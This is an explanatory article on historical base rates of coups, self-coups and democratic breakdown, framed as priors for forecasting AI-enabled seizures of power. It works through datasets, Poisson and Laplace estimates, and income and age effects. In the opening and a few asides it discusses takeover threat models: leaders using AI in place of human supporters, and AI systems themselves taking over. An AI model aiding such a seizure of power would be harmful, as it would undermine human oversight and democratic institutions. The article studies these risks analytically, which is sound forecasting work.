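# Base rates of coups, autocratization and democratic backsliding as priors for AI scenarios

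## Base rates, reference classes and the events being counted

A coup d'état is an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. Political scientists have counted coups, other seizures of power and declines in democracy for more than half a century, and they have recorded how long the resulting rulers and regimes last. Forecasters have recently begun using these counts to estimate how likely it is that someone will take over a state with the help of artificial intelligence (AI).

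An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of state power by a person or small group that relies on advanced AI instead of human supporters. According to *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), the people most likely to stage one are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, which build the most capable systems.

Nobody has yet used AI to seize power, but many people have tried to seize power without it, and they faced much the same problem. They had to remove a government, or escape the limits on their own office, and they needed soldiers, officials and judges to help or at least fail to stop them. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Tom Davidson began with this record, in which mature democracies have withstood military coups well and takeovers by their own leaders less well, and then asked what AI would change. Starting from history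 also makes disagreements easier to locate, because two people with opposite views of AI can accept the same count of past coups and argue about how far to move from it.

### From a count to a probability

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class, such as all states since 1950 or only wealthy democracies. Researchers usually express it per country-year, meaning one country observed for one year. A prior is the probability a forecaster gives a future event before weighing evidence specific to the case. A forecaster who thinks the reference class is a poor match for that case may set the prior well above or below the base rate.

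Contributors to a public forecasting site were estimating the chance of a successful coup within six months, apparently somewhere in Africa. johnnycaffeine (2024) judged by eye that 30–35% of six-month periods since 2000 had contained one, then raised the estimate slightly because French and other European troops had recently left the region. The historical share was the prior, which forecasters call the outside view, and the troop withdrawal was evidence specific to the case, which they call the inside view.

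Another contributor, ctsats, did the arithmetic on the site of the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024). For 1960–2023 the data gave 1.65 successful coups a year. To turn that into a probability ctsats used a Poisson model, which treats events as arriving independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ per year, the chance of exactly k events in a year is

λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

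Setting k to zero gives e^(−λ), the chance of a year with no coup, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). With λ = 1.65, that is about 81%.

The forecasters' figure of 1.65 almost certainly covers Africa alone, since they were discussing Cameroon and French troops. It is too low for a worldwide figure. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, the dataset behind the calculation, found 227 successful coups worldwide in 61 years, or 3.7 a year. At that rate, the same formula gives a probability of about 98%. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* puts the dataset's total at 245 successes by 2024, which lowers the rate to 3.3 a year and the probability to 96%.

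ctsats halved the annual probability of 81% to get a six-month figure of 40%, but the rate should be halved instead. That gives a rate of 0.825 and a six-month probability of 1 − e^(−0.825), or about 56%. The result also depends on which years are used to estimate the rate. When johnnycaffeine asked for the same calculation from 2000 onward, the rate fell to roughly 1.0 a year and the annual probability to about 65%. Neither period is inherently correct, so a forecaster has to decide whether the present still resembles the 1960s and 1970s.

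The rate has also varied over time, whereas it is constant in the model. Powell and Thyne count twelve successful coups in each of 1963 and 1966. At a constant 3.7 a year, a Poisson process would produce a year with twelve or more about once in two thousand years. Coups cluster in time, so a long-run average understates the risk in some periods and overstates it in others.

The larger limitation is that near-certainty about the world is little help in estimating the risk to any one country. If 3.3 successful coups a year were spread evenly over the 179 countries classified in *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), each would face a risk of about 1.8% a year (somewhat more in the early decades, when there were fewer states). That figure is far too high for Denmark and too low for Niger, because the risk was never even. Only 94 states had coup attempts between 1950 and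 2010, and only 12 of the 457 attempts were in Europe. Four of those 12 succeeded, which implies about a 6% chance per year of a successful coup anywhere on the continent.

For many of the countries that interest AI forecasters, the national count of successful coups is zero. Using a rate of zero as the prior would imply that a coup is impossible, so forecasters have to borrow cases from elsewhere, and their estimate then depends mostly on which reference class they choose. Some borrow from well outside politics. *AGI catastrophe and takeover*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about AI systems themselves taking over, uses the fate of other species as one of its classes. When a reader proposed the fate of other human subspecies as a closer match, the author found that rate very uncertain but probably similar, and gave the species class more weight. A later section discusses a serious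 objection to the whole method, which is that no past cases may be close enough.

### Coups, self-coups and democratic decline

In everyday usage, "coup" covers events that researchers record in separate datasets. Anyone who takes a base rate from one of these datasets needs to know which events it excludes.

Powell and Thyne define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by members of the state apparatus to unseat the chief executive. This definition includes the officers' overthrow of Mali's elected government in March 2012, but not the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979, because that army was a foreign force. It also excludes plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression.

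An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet hardliners who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 kept him out for only three, so their attempt counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne still apply the rule. When they entered an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, they gave themselves a week to code the outcome. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as they admit, but a researcher can check it without guessing what the plotters wanted.

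An attack by a crowd alone does not count as a coup attempt. The 2023 riot in Brasília had the kind of target a coup requires but lacked open participation by soldiers, police or civilian officials. The Loop's *Brazil's 8 January insurrection* classifies it, along with the attack on the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021, as "coup advocacy", meaning steps taken to encourage a coup by people who cannot carry one out themselves.

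A self-coup is an illegal move by a sitting leader to escape constitutional limits or stay in power, as when Alberto Fujimori suspended Peru's constitution in 1992. Powell and Thyne removed 52 self-coups from their list of candidate coups because a leader who seizes extra powers does not unseat the executive. Coup rates calculated from their data therefore exclude self-coups.

Executive aggrandizement has a similar result, but it happens slowly. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, gave this name to the step-by-step weakening of checks on an elected leader, often by formally legal means. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won a 2010 referendum that let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law extended the justice minister's control over the judiciary, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts.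 Each step was authorized by a vote or an elected official's decree, so the takeover has no single date.

Bermeo distinguishes aggrandizement from the sudden self-coup, which she calls an "executive coup", and *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown* follows her. Davidson uses "executive coup" for both, and his main example, Venezuela, is a gradual case, so a rate for sudden self-coups would badly understate how often the events he has in mind occur. The term "incumbent takeover" means the end of a democracy at the hands of its own elected leader, so it covers both routes when they succeed.

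The remaining terms describe what happens to a country's institutions, whoever is responsible. Autocratization is any substantial decline in a country's level of democracy, whether the country starts as a democracy or an autocracy. Researchers at the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project detect it using scores that draw on the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Their *Democracy Report* (Nord et al.) lists 44 countries as autocratizing at the end of 2025. Some were already autocracies, such as Togo, where it says autocracy has deepened.

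Democratic backsliding is autocratization that begins in a democracy. For example, Nord and colleagues report that the United States lost its long-held status as a liberal democracy in 2025, but they still class it as an electoral democracy. Democratic breakdown is backsliding that turns a democracy into an autocracy, as happened in Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century and an autocracy by 2020.

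These categories overlap because some are defined by method and others by result. The Mali coup of 2012, for example, was also a democratic breakdown, so adding a rate of coups to a rate of breakdowns would count it twice. Using the coup rate alone would miss Venezuela, where democracy broke down without a successful coup.

AI-enabled coups also fit these categories awkwardly. If a general used autonomous weapons to depose a president, Powell and Thyne's definition would cover it. If the president used them to ignore the courts, the event would count as a self-coup. If the head of an AI company seized the state from outside, no coup dataset of this kind would record it, because the perpetrator must come from within the state apparatus. Since this definition leaves almost no historical cases of such a seizure to count, their absence is poor evidence that one is unlikely.

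### Attempt, success and holding

A single figure for "the risk of a coup" hides three separate questions: how often someone makes an attempt (a), how often an attempt succeeds (s), and how often the person who seized power goes on to hold it (h). For a given country and year, the chance that someone seizes power and keeps it is roughly

a × s × h

where s is the share of attempts that succeed and h the share of successes that last. The product is only as good as the match between its parts. An a that counts military coups does not go with an s from self-coups.

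Lists of coups give a, the number of attempts per country-year. Powell and Thyne recommend Polity IV, a dataset on political regimes, for seizures of power by leaders already in office. They recommend Archigos, a dataset of political leaders, for irregular leader change in general, meaning the removal of a leader outside a country's rules by coup, revolt or other force. All these sources miss plotters who gave up or whom the police caught early, so a measures open attempts and is a poor guide to how many people would like to try. Aggrandizement is even harder to count, because nobody announces its start and it shows up in V-Dem's scores only once institutions have weakened.

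For coups, s comes from the same lists, and about half of recorded attempts succeed. Omitting failed attempts inflates that share. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power and failed because he could not win support throughout the military. A dataset restricted to military plotters would omit his attempt. Even a complete list has a bias that no coding rule can remove, because plotters act when they think they have a good chance. The success rate would probably be lower for attempts made at random. For aggrandizement, the nearest equivalent to s is the share of backsliding episodes that end in breakdown.

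Coup lists do not help estimate h, because they count a coup as successful once its leaders have held power for seven days. Haiti's military overthrew Jean-Bertrand Aristide in 1991, and an international intervention brought him back in 1994. Frank Bainimarama took power in Fiji in 2006, ruled by decree for more than seven years and then won an election. Both coups count as successes, but the first ended in reversal and the second in entrenchment, which means holding seized power over time against removal. The evidence for h comes instead from records of how long leaders stay in office and how long regimes survive. Any value of h needs a time horizon, because the share of rulers who last one year is always at least as large as the share who last ten.

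These quantities should be kept separate because AI might change each by a different amount, as a later section explains. Separating them also shows how quickly modest changes compound. Suppose a hypothetical country has one attempt every 200 years, half of attempts succeed, and two in five successful plotters are still in power a decade later. The annual chance of a seizure that lasts is then 0.005 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 1 in 1,000. Raising each of the three values by half would more than triple that chance, to about 1 in 300.

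## Coup datasets and the trend since 1950

Coup counts differ between datasets. According to VOA's *Coups in Africa*, Powell and Thyne recorded 492 attempts worldwide between 1950 and October 2023, of which 245 succeeded. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026. Most of the gap comes from what each team decided to include.

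### How the lists are built

Powell and Thyne began with 2,141 candidate events from fourteen earlier datasets. Many entries lacked a day or a month. After matching these with better-dated records, they still had 1,259 alleged coups to check, mostly against newspaper archives, and they rejected about 810 of them.

They found no evidence that anything had happened in 171 of the rejected cases. Another 167 involved no open move to take power, and most of these were plots or rumours. A further 153 were attacks by rebels. The rest included protests, assassinations, foreign invasions and self-coups. Most rejected cases fit the definitions of the researchers who first listed them, so the high rejection rate mainly reflects a narrower definition of a coup.

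The Cline Center uses a broader definition, which includes events that rebels initiated and those in which a sitting leader seized more power. It requires at least two sources for each event. Its 1,161 events comprise 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies, meaning plots that the authorities stopped before anyone acted. The success rate is 54% if conspiracies are left out and 41% if they are counted as failures.

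Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) introduced a third dataset, Colpus, in *The Varieties of Coups D'état*. It records who the plotters were, what they wanted and how they were connected to the ruling regime, and it separates coups that end a regime from coups that only replace its leader. This distinction matters in cases like Mali, where Colonel Assimi Goïta overthrew an elected president in August 2020 and nine months later removed the transitional president he had helped to install. Powell and Thyne count both as successful coups, but only the first is much evidence of the risk to an elected government.

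Agreement among these lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because their compilers borrow from one another. The Cline Center added events from Powell and Thyne's data in an early revision. It later added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 from Colpus.

### Two disputed events

The United States has had either one coup attempt since 1945 or none, depending on the dataset. The Cline Center (2022) includes the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, which it labels both a "dissident coup" and an "auto-coup", its term for a self-coup. The attack falls outside Powell and Thyne's rules. The American base rate for coup attempts is therefore roughly 1.2% a year in the Cline Center's data and zero in Powell and Thyne's.

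Chad is a harder case for Powell and Thyne's definition. In April 2021 President Idriss Déby died after fighting with rebels. The army then dissolved the government and the National Assembly and put his son Mahamat in charge. It did not unseat a sitting executive, because Déby was already dead. Powell and Thyne evidently count it anyway, since the total of nine successful African coups that VOA reports for 2020–2023 is correct only if it includes Chad.

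### The trend

Coup attempts worldwide were most frequent in the mid-1960s, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. The 1970s had around a dozen a year, according to *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* from the Institute for Advanced Study. Powell and Thyne's data show an average of 7.5 a year for 1950–2010. An update through 2015, described in *Count of coups by Powell and Thyne*, brought the total to 474, which implies 3.4 a year from 2011 to 2015. The Conversation reported no coups in 2018.

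The decade-by-decade figures below cover Africa, the region with the most coup attempts. VOA took the figures through 2019 from Powell and Thyne. The last row extends them to November 2026 using the events listed in the next table.

| Period | Attempts in Africa | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1959 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 1960–1969 | 41 | 25 | 61% |
| 1970–1979 | 42 | 18 | 43% |
| 1980–1989 | 39 | 22 | 56% |
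| 1990–1999 | 39 | 16 | 41% |
| 2000–2009 | 22 | 8 | 36% |
| 2010–2019 | 17 | 8 | 47% |
| 2020–2026 | 19 | 11 | 58% |

Africa had as many coup attempts in the 1990s as in the 1980s, so attempts there fell about a decade after the Cold War ended. Powell told VOA that during the Cold War, whoever controlled the capital could expect foreign recognition. Other governments have since become less tolerant of coups, especially after 2000, and he thinks plotters now wait for conditions in which they can survive the response.

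A simple model in *coups and regimes*, a statistical study of regime types, helps to show what such a change would do. Let p be the chance of success, B the benefit of succeeding and C the cost of failing. A plotter who weighs these will act only if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged, if p > C / (B + C). When benefit and cost are equal, the threshold is one half. Sanctions make success less valuable, which lowers B and raises the threshold. There should then be fewer attempts, and a larger share of them should succeed.

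The fall in attempts fits this account, but the evidence on success rates is mixed. VOA concluded from its African figures that coups were becoming more effective. Pew Research Center (2017) had concluded the opposite from the Center for Systemic Peace's worldwide list, in which only a quarter of the 24 attempts since 2010 had succeeded. The African numbers since 2020 are also too small to show whether the success rate has risen. If each attempt had an even chance of succeeding, 19 attempts would produce 11 or more successes about one time in three. Powell and Thyne's long-run success rate of about half is still the safer starting point.

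### Coups and attempts since 2020

The next table applies Powell and Thyne's definition as closely as the public record allows. Through October 2023 its African entries match their totals.

| Year | Successful coups | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Mali (August) | |
| 2021 | Myanmar (February), Chad (April), Mali (May), Guinea (September), Sudan (October) | Niger (March), Sudan (September) |
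| 2022 | Burkina Faso (January and September) | Guinea-Bissau (February), São Tomé and Príncipe (November) |
| 2023 | Niger (July), Gabon (August) | Sudan (April), Sierra Leone (November) |
| 2024 | | Bolivia (June) |
| 2025 | Madagascar (October), Guinea-Bissau (November) | Benin (December) |
| 2026 | | Niger (August) |

That makes 21 attempts in just under seven years, 12 of them successful. In Guinea-Bissau, the army seized power on 26 November 2025, before officials could announce the results of an election. The junta's leader, General Horta N'Tam, promised to hand power to civilians within a year, but the junta was still in power on the anniversary, according to allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026).

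The most recent attempt was in Niger on 29 August 2026. Soldiers fought for several hours in the capital, Niamey, against forces loyal to General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who took power in the 2023 coup. Junior officers and troops from the front line against jihadist groups apparently took part. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou argues that juntas create this danger for themselves by promising security and failing to deliver it, while the lower ranks suffer the consequences. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026) reported that Russian forces intervened during the mutiny.

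The definition excludes several well-known events from the table. The Taliban, who took over Afghanistan in 2021, and the rebels who toppled Bashar al-Assad in Syria in 2024 came from outside the state. South Korea's president was already in office when he declared martial law in December 2024, so that was a self-coup. Bangladesh is less clear, because mass protests drove out Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina in August 2024, but some lists count this as a coup by the army. The attack in Kinshasa in May 2024 is also doubtful, because its leader, Christian Malanga, was an opposition politician living abroad.

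Sudan's entry for April 2023 is debatable too. It marks the day a paramilitary force attacked the army, starting a civil war. VOA notes that the attack is classified in the data as an attempted coup.

### The rate per country-year

*Coups and regimes* reports 491 coup attempts in a little over 12,000 country-years from 1950 to 2023, or about 4 per 100 country-years. Of these, 245 succeeded, or about 2 per 100 country-years.

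For the ten years from December 2016 to November 2026, three more events join the 21 in the table: successful coups in Zimbabwe in 2017 and Sudan in April 2019, and a failed attempt in Gabon in January 2019. That gives 24 attempts and 14 successes. Across the 179 countries that V-Dem classifies, ten years make 1,790 country-years, so the rates are:

- attempts: 24 / 1,790, or about 1.3 per 100 country-years
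- successful coups: 14 / 1,790, or about 0.8 per 100 country-years

Both are well under half the long-run rate, even though the period includes what the United Nations secretary-general called "an epidemic" of coups in 2021. Attempts did increase, from a total of three in the roughly three years before 2020 to about three a year afterwards. But the increase began from an exceptionally low level, and attempts since 2020 have still averaged less than half the pace of 1950–2010.

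An average country's coup risk is 2% a year over the long run and 0.8% a year in the recent period. The recent figure seems the better default for forecasting the next few years, because the Cold War conditions behind much of the older record have gone. However, it rests on only 14 successful coups, so a few more or fewer would change it noticeably.

### Where coups happen

Between 1950 and 2010, Africa had 37% of all coup attempts and the Americas had 32%. Since 2020, Africa has had 19 of the 21 attempts, and the other two were in Myanmar and Bolivia. Latin America had two or three attempts a year in the earlier period and now has almost none.

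Regional rates also depend on how the compiler assigns countries to regions. Powell and Thyne's original count for Europe was 12 attempts and four successes. VOA, using later data, gives 17 attempts and eight successes, probably because it places Turkey in Europe. The change raises the estimated annual chance of a successful coup somewhere in Europe from about 6% to about 10%, although no new coup had succeeded there.

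Within regions, coups recur in the same countries. Bolivia has had more than 20 attempts since 1950, and Sudan has had 18. Of the 12 successful coups since 2020, 11 were in countries that had a previous successful coup. The exception was Gabon, where two earlier attempts had failed.

By the end of 2015, 96 countries had at least one coup attempt on record, which leaves about 83 of V-Dem's 179 countries with none. In the decade from December 2016, the countries with a recorded attempt had 13 successful coups, or about 1.4 per 100 country-years, while those without had one, in Zimbabwe, or about 0.1 per 100. For a country with no recorded attempt, the lower figure is a much better prior than the world average, though it is rough and depends on a single event.

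Coups recur partly because they often leave soldiers in charge, and those soldiers are vulnerable to other soldiers. Military regimes account for 5.6% of country-years in *coups and regimes* but more than 22% of coup attempts. That is about 16 attempts per 100 country-years, four times the average. Powell also describes a "coup trap", in which one coup sets off rivalries within the army and leads to others. Mali had four attempts in a decade after twenty years without any.

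Some of the pattern comes from lasting conditions such as poverty, which make both the first coup and the next one more likely. Coup risk can also fall over time, even in countries with many past attempts. Bolivia's first 23 attempts came before 1985, and nearly forty years passed before the next. Nigeria had eight attempts, six of them successful, but has transferred power through elections since 1999.

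### Missing failures and invented plots

Failed coups are easier to miss than successful ones, because they leave no new ruler and may last only an hour at a barracks far from any foreign reporter. Powell and Thyne cite the *New York Times* for 77% of their events, so they tested whether this reliance had biased their list by checking whether the alleged coups for which they had found no evidence clustered in particular regions or years. They found no statistically significant pattern. This is only partly reassuring, because the test covers only events that earlier researchers had listed and therefore leaves out any failed coups that nobody recorded.

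Direct evidence shows that some failed coups are missing from Powell and Thyne's data. A data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) goes through their cases one by one and has a section on failed attempts they had not identified, but none on missed successes. The Center for Systemic Peace had counted 328 failed attempts by 2017, while Powell and Thyne's data had only 247 by 2023, although differences in definition may explain part of that gap.

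Datasets that miss failed coups understate the attempt rate and overstate the share of attempts that succeed. These errors cancel when the two are multiplied, because the product is the number of successful coups per country-year. The figures of 2% and 0.8% are therefore more reliable than the attempt rates or the success rate of one half.

Conspiracies are the least reliable category. Counts can be too low because the best-kept plots go unrecorded, or too high because governments invent plots. In one of Powell and Thyne's examples, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers in October 2000 over an alleged plot, and outsiders could not tell whether the officers would ever have acted. Mali's junta said in August 2025 that it had foiled a plot backed by French intelligence. A base rate that includes the Cline Center's 281 conspiracies therefore relies partly on claims by governments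 like these.

Coup counts also change when researchers recheck past events. In early 2024 the Cline Center listed 443 realized coups, 352 attempts and 205 conspiracies. Two years later the number of realized coups had grown by 7%, attempts by 16% and conspiracies by 37%. Most of the additions came from rechecking other researchers' lists, and few were new events. The center also reclassifies individual events. It first classed a Brazilian case from December 2022 as an attempted coup and later as a conspiracy. In February 2026 it withdrew a new version of the dataset within about a week because it had wrongly marked an event dated 26 November 2025, the day of Guinea-Bissau's coup, as a conspiracy.

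Powell and Thyne's data are about to change too. With the Niger entry in August 2026, they announced larger updates that would lead to "substantial revisions". If the Cline Center's experience is a guide, failed attempts will increase more than successes, and the success rate will fall. Earlier versions will stay in a public archive, so a forecaster who notes which version a prior came from can later check whether a change in the rate reflects new events or only revisions to the data.

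## Why coups are rare in wealthy, long-lived democracies

Coups have overthrown many poor democracies and almost no rich ones. Long-established democracies have also rarely fallen to coups, but most of them are rich, so the effect of age is harder to isolate and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for income.

### Income and the coup trap

Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982, allowing for the possibility that poverty causes coups and that coups keep countries poor. They found that poverty made coups much more likely, while coups had little effect on later growth. They also found a "coup trap", in which one coup makes another more likely, after accounting for income. Collier and Hoeffler (2005) later found the same combination of low income, weak growth and repeated coups in Africa.

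In Londregan and Poole's sample, coups were 21 times more likely in the poorest countries than in the wealthiest. The Globalist cites a study, apparently Londregan and Poole's, in which each doubling of income per person cut the chance of a successful coup by 40–70%, depending on the region.

Later work supports the lower end of that range. In *Is democracy in danger*, Treisman (2021) modelled the risk that a coup would end a democracy, using three definitions of democracy and controlling for growth, age, past breakdowns and several other factors. His coefficients imply that doubling income cuts the risk by 42% under one definition and 47% under another. The third definition, which uses ratings that begin only in 1972, gives an effect of similar size, but there were too few coups to rule out chance.

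Wealth seems to protect dictators from coups less than it protects democracies. *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, a study of coups in autocracies, found that a recession raised the probability of a coup attempt the following year by 47%, while income level had only a weak effect. Forecasters should therefore be wary of lowering their estimate of an autocracy's coup risk because it is rich.

### The $6,055 threshold

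Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, followed 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990. A democracy with income per person under $1,000 had a 12.5% chance of breaking down each year and an expected lifespan of eight years. Between $1,000 and $2,000, the annual risk was 5.7%, and it kept falling as income rose.

No democracy broke down at an income above Argentina's in 1975, the year before its army seized power. That income was $6,055 in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries, or very roughly $15,000–19,000 in today's money. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above this level and all survived, while 39 of the 69 poorer democracies fell. Przeworski, Limongi and two co-authors extended the analysis in *Democracy and Development* (2000).

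The exact threshold depends heavily on Argentina, which accounts for three of the four breakdowns at incomes above $4,000. Without Argentina, the highest income at which a democracy fell would be Uruguay's $4,034 in 1973.

Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, examined 1920 to 2019 and concluded that wealthy democracies remain very likely to endure, provided their wealth does not come from oil or minerals. Their main exception is Turkey, where an elected leader was responsible for the breakdown of democracy. Wealth may protect less well against takeovers by elected leaders, particularly in unequal countries, as Rau and Stokes (2024) argue.

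Whether income itself protects against coups is less clear. *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2004) found that the association between income and democracy disappeared after controlling for each country's fixed characteristics. Some countries may have a history that made them both rich and democratic. This hardly matters for a prior, because a correlation is enough to pick a reference class. But if a country suddenly became much richer, a forecaster should not assume that its coup risk would fall to match.

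### Age and consolidation

An old democracy may have survived because it is secure or because it has been lucky. Milan Svolik's 2008 article *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* separates the two by assuming that some democracies are consolidated, meaning that they no longer face a meaningful risk of reverting to autocracy. If π is the share that are consolidated and U(t) is the chance that an unconsolidated democracy lasts t years, the share of all democracies that last t years is

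π + (1 − π) × U(t)

The chance that a democracy still standing after t years is consolidated is therefore

π / [π + (1 − π) × U(t)]

Suppose half of new democracies are consolidated and face no risk of breakdown, while the others each have a 5% chance of breaking down every year. After 20 years, a surviving democracy has a 74% chance of being consolidated. After 50 years, that chance is 93%, and the average annual risk among survivors has fallen from 2.5% to about 0.4%. The average falls because fragile democracies break down and leave the group, even though each country's own risk stays the same.

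Svolik found that richer democracies were more likely to be consolidated. Among unconsolidated democracies, recessions affected how soon they fell, but income did not. In a later article, *Which Democracies Will Last* (2014), he looked for an age at which the risk to a democracy drops sharply, and found one for coups but not for takeovers by elected leaders. According to Treisman, the drop comes after about 20 years.

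Treisman found that a longer democratic history reduced the risk of a coup under all three definitions, but the effect was statistically significant under only one. A democracy's age probably protects against coups, though nobody has measured this effect as reliably as the effect of income.

### Near misses and exceptions

Greece fits the income rule. When colonels seized power there in April 1967, income per person was $3,176, about half the threshold.

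France in 1958 is harder to classify. That May, French officers and settlers took control of Algiers, and paratroopers then seized Corsica. A landing near Paris appeared to be next, and the National Assembly voted Charles de Gaulle into office. The Polity dataset records this as a democratic breakdown, but Treisman left it out because de Gaulle's return fitted none of his categories (coup, civil war, invasion or takeover by an incumbent). It does not fit Powell and Thyne's definition either, because the revolt was illegal but the transfer of power was legal. Any count of zero for rich democracies therefore depends partly on how coders classify a government that gives way to a threat.

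In 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop de Gaulle from negotiating Algerian independence. He appealed to the troops on radio and television, many conscripts refused to follow the plotters, and the revolt collapsed within days.

In Spain, civil guards held the parliament at gunpoint overnight in February 1981 while a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos ordered the army to uphold the constitution, and most commanders obeyed. Spain's income per person had reached $7,390 by 1976, but the country had held its first free election in four decades less than four years before the coup attempt.

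Venezuela's income per person was $6,939 in 1957, shortly before it became a democracy. Its elected governments survived several coup attempts in the early 1960s and two more in 1992. All 13 coup attempts in the country since 1950 have failed. If each had an even chance of success, all 13 would fail about once in 8,000 times. The attempts were not independent, and some were against unelected governments, but the record suggests that coup attempts in richer countries are rare and also fail unusually often.

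Thailand is the most serious exception. Its army overthrew an elected prime minister in September 2006 and seized power again in May 2014. Rough conversions put the country's income near the threshold in 2006 and probably above it by 2014. If so, a coup has broken the rule that no democracy falls above $6,055. Thailand had also had many earlier coups, so the coup trap seems to have outweighed the protection of income.

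### What zero events can show

If an event has probability p each year, the chance of seeing none in n years is (1 − p)^n. The rule of three finds the highest value of p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing nothing:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For Przeworski and Limongi's 736 country-years, the upper bound is 3/736, or 0.41% a year. This is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the data, so it is too pessimistic as a best guess.

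Laplace's rule of succession gives a best guess. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset, then after n years without an event, the chance of one in the next year is 1/(n + 2). Here that is 1/738, or 0.14%.

*Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* does a similar calculation for age. Democracies at least 50 years old had no breakdowns in 1,076 country-years, which gives an upper bound of 0.28% and a Laplace estimate of 0.09% for the annual risk of breakdown.

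The table shows how the answer changes with the reference class. The income classes use Przeworski and Limongi's counts for 1950–1990. With k breakdowns, the Laplace estimate becomes (k + 1)/(n + 2), and the upper bound comes from the Poisson model.

| Democracies included | Breakdowns | Country-years | Laplace estimate, per year | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 1,611 | 2.5% | 3.2% |
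| Income above $4,000 | 4 | 960 | 0.52% | 0.95% |
| Income above $5,000 | 2 | 853 | 0.35% | 0.74% |
| Income above $6,055 | 0 | 736 | 0.14% | 0.41% |
| At least 50 years old | 0 | 1,076 | 0.09% | 0.28% |

These are rates of democratic breakdown by any route, so they include takeovers by elected leaders and leave out failed coups such as Spain's.

The $6,055 row is also too favourable, because Przeworski and Limongi set the threshold just above the income of the richest democracy that had fallen, which guaranteed that there would be no breakdowns above it. A threshold of $5,000, chosen in advance, would have had two breakdowns above it and given a Laplace estimate two and a half times as high.

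Both formulas also assume that every country-year is an independent trial, but a recession can threaten many democracies at once, and one dangerous president can raise the risk for four years. *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* notes that its 1,076 country-years come from only 25 countries. Counting each country as one observation would raise the Laplace estimate to 3.7%, which is much too high for an annual risk because most of the countries were observed for decades. The analysis settles on 0.2–1%, equivalent to about 100 to 500 independent years. This range is a judgement, but a sensible way to allow for clustering.

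Statistical models can give much smaller estimates by extrapolating beyond the observed cases. Przeworski once put the chance that either side in the United States would reject an election result at 1 in 1.8 million. Under the rule of three alone, supporting that figure would take more than five million elections without a rejection. According to Good Authority, Treisman's less extreme model put the American risk of breakdown in 2016 at less than 1 in 3,000 a year, about a quarter of the Laplace estimate for rich democracies.

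The form of government can seem to change the estimated risk of a coup even more. One contributor to an online forum put the base rate for the United States at about 0.3%, but at about 3% using presidential democracies as the reference class. The contributor gave no case count or time span for either figure. If 3% is an annual rate, it is higher than the worldwide average of 2% for successful coups since 1950. If it covers five years, like the same contributor's estimate for Chile in the 1970s, it is about 0.6% a year.

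The contributor reasonably worried that the other very old democracies, such as Britain and Sweden, are parliamentary. But the tenfold increase probably reflects the fact that many presidential democracies were poor Latin American countries during the Cold War. Once Treisman controlled for income and history, presidential systems had 1.8 times the coup risk of other democracies under one definition and slightly lower risk under the other two. None of these differences was statistically significant.

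A reasonable prior for a successful coup in a rich, old democracy is about 0.1% a year, though the data are also consistent with 0.4%. The 0.1% figure also matches the recent rate in countries with no previous coup attempt, although the two groups overlap.

### Why plotters fail or never try

One explanation is that professional officers who could seize power choose not to, because they regard politics as outside their job. *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, an LSE student project covering 150 countries over four decades, found that military influence in government was by far the strongest predictor of coup risk, though some of that influence is a legacy of earlier coups. Treisman's review of Latin American cases also supports this explanation, finding that before each of five breakdowns in Argentina and Uruguay, the military had favoured dictatorship and held radical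 policy views.

Legitimacy works in much the same way, but it also influences people outside the officer corps. The conscripts in Algeria and the commanders in Spain received orders from both sides and obeyed the government they considered lawful. Civil servants, judges and regional governments can also refuse to obey plotters. The forum contributor suggested that federalism helps the United States because plotters who captured Washington would still face the state governments, though little research tests this.

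Przeworski and Limongi explain the rarity of coups in rich democracies by self-interest. In a democracy each faction gets a share of national income, whereas a fight over dictatorship gives everything to the winner and destroys part of the economy. The fight is less attractive in a rich country because extra income is worth less to people who are already rich, and a rich economy takes longer to recover from the damage. (The point about extra income requires its value to fall quickly as people get richer. If utility is logarithmic, doubling an income is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one.) This reasoning could deter even a general without scruples. It still depends indirectly on people refusing to cooperate, because a coup that nobody resists need not destroy much.

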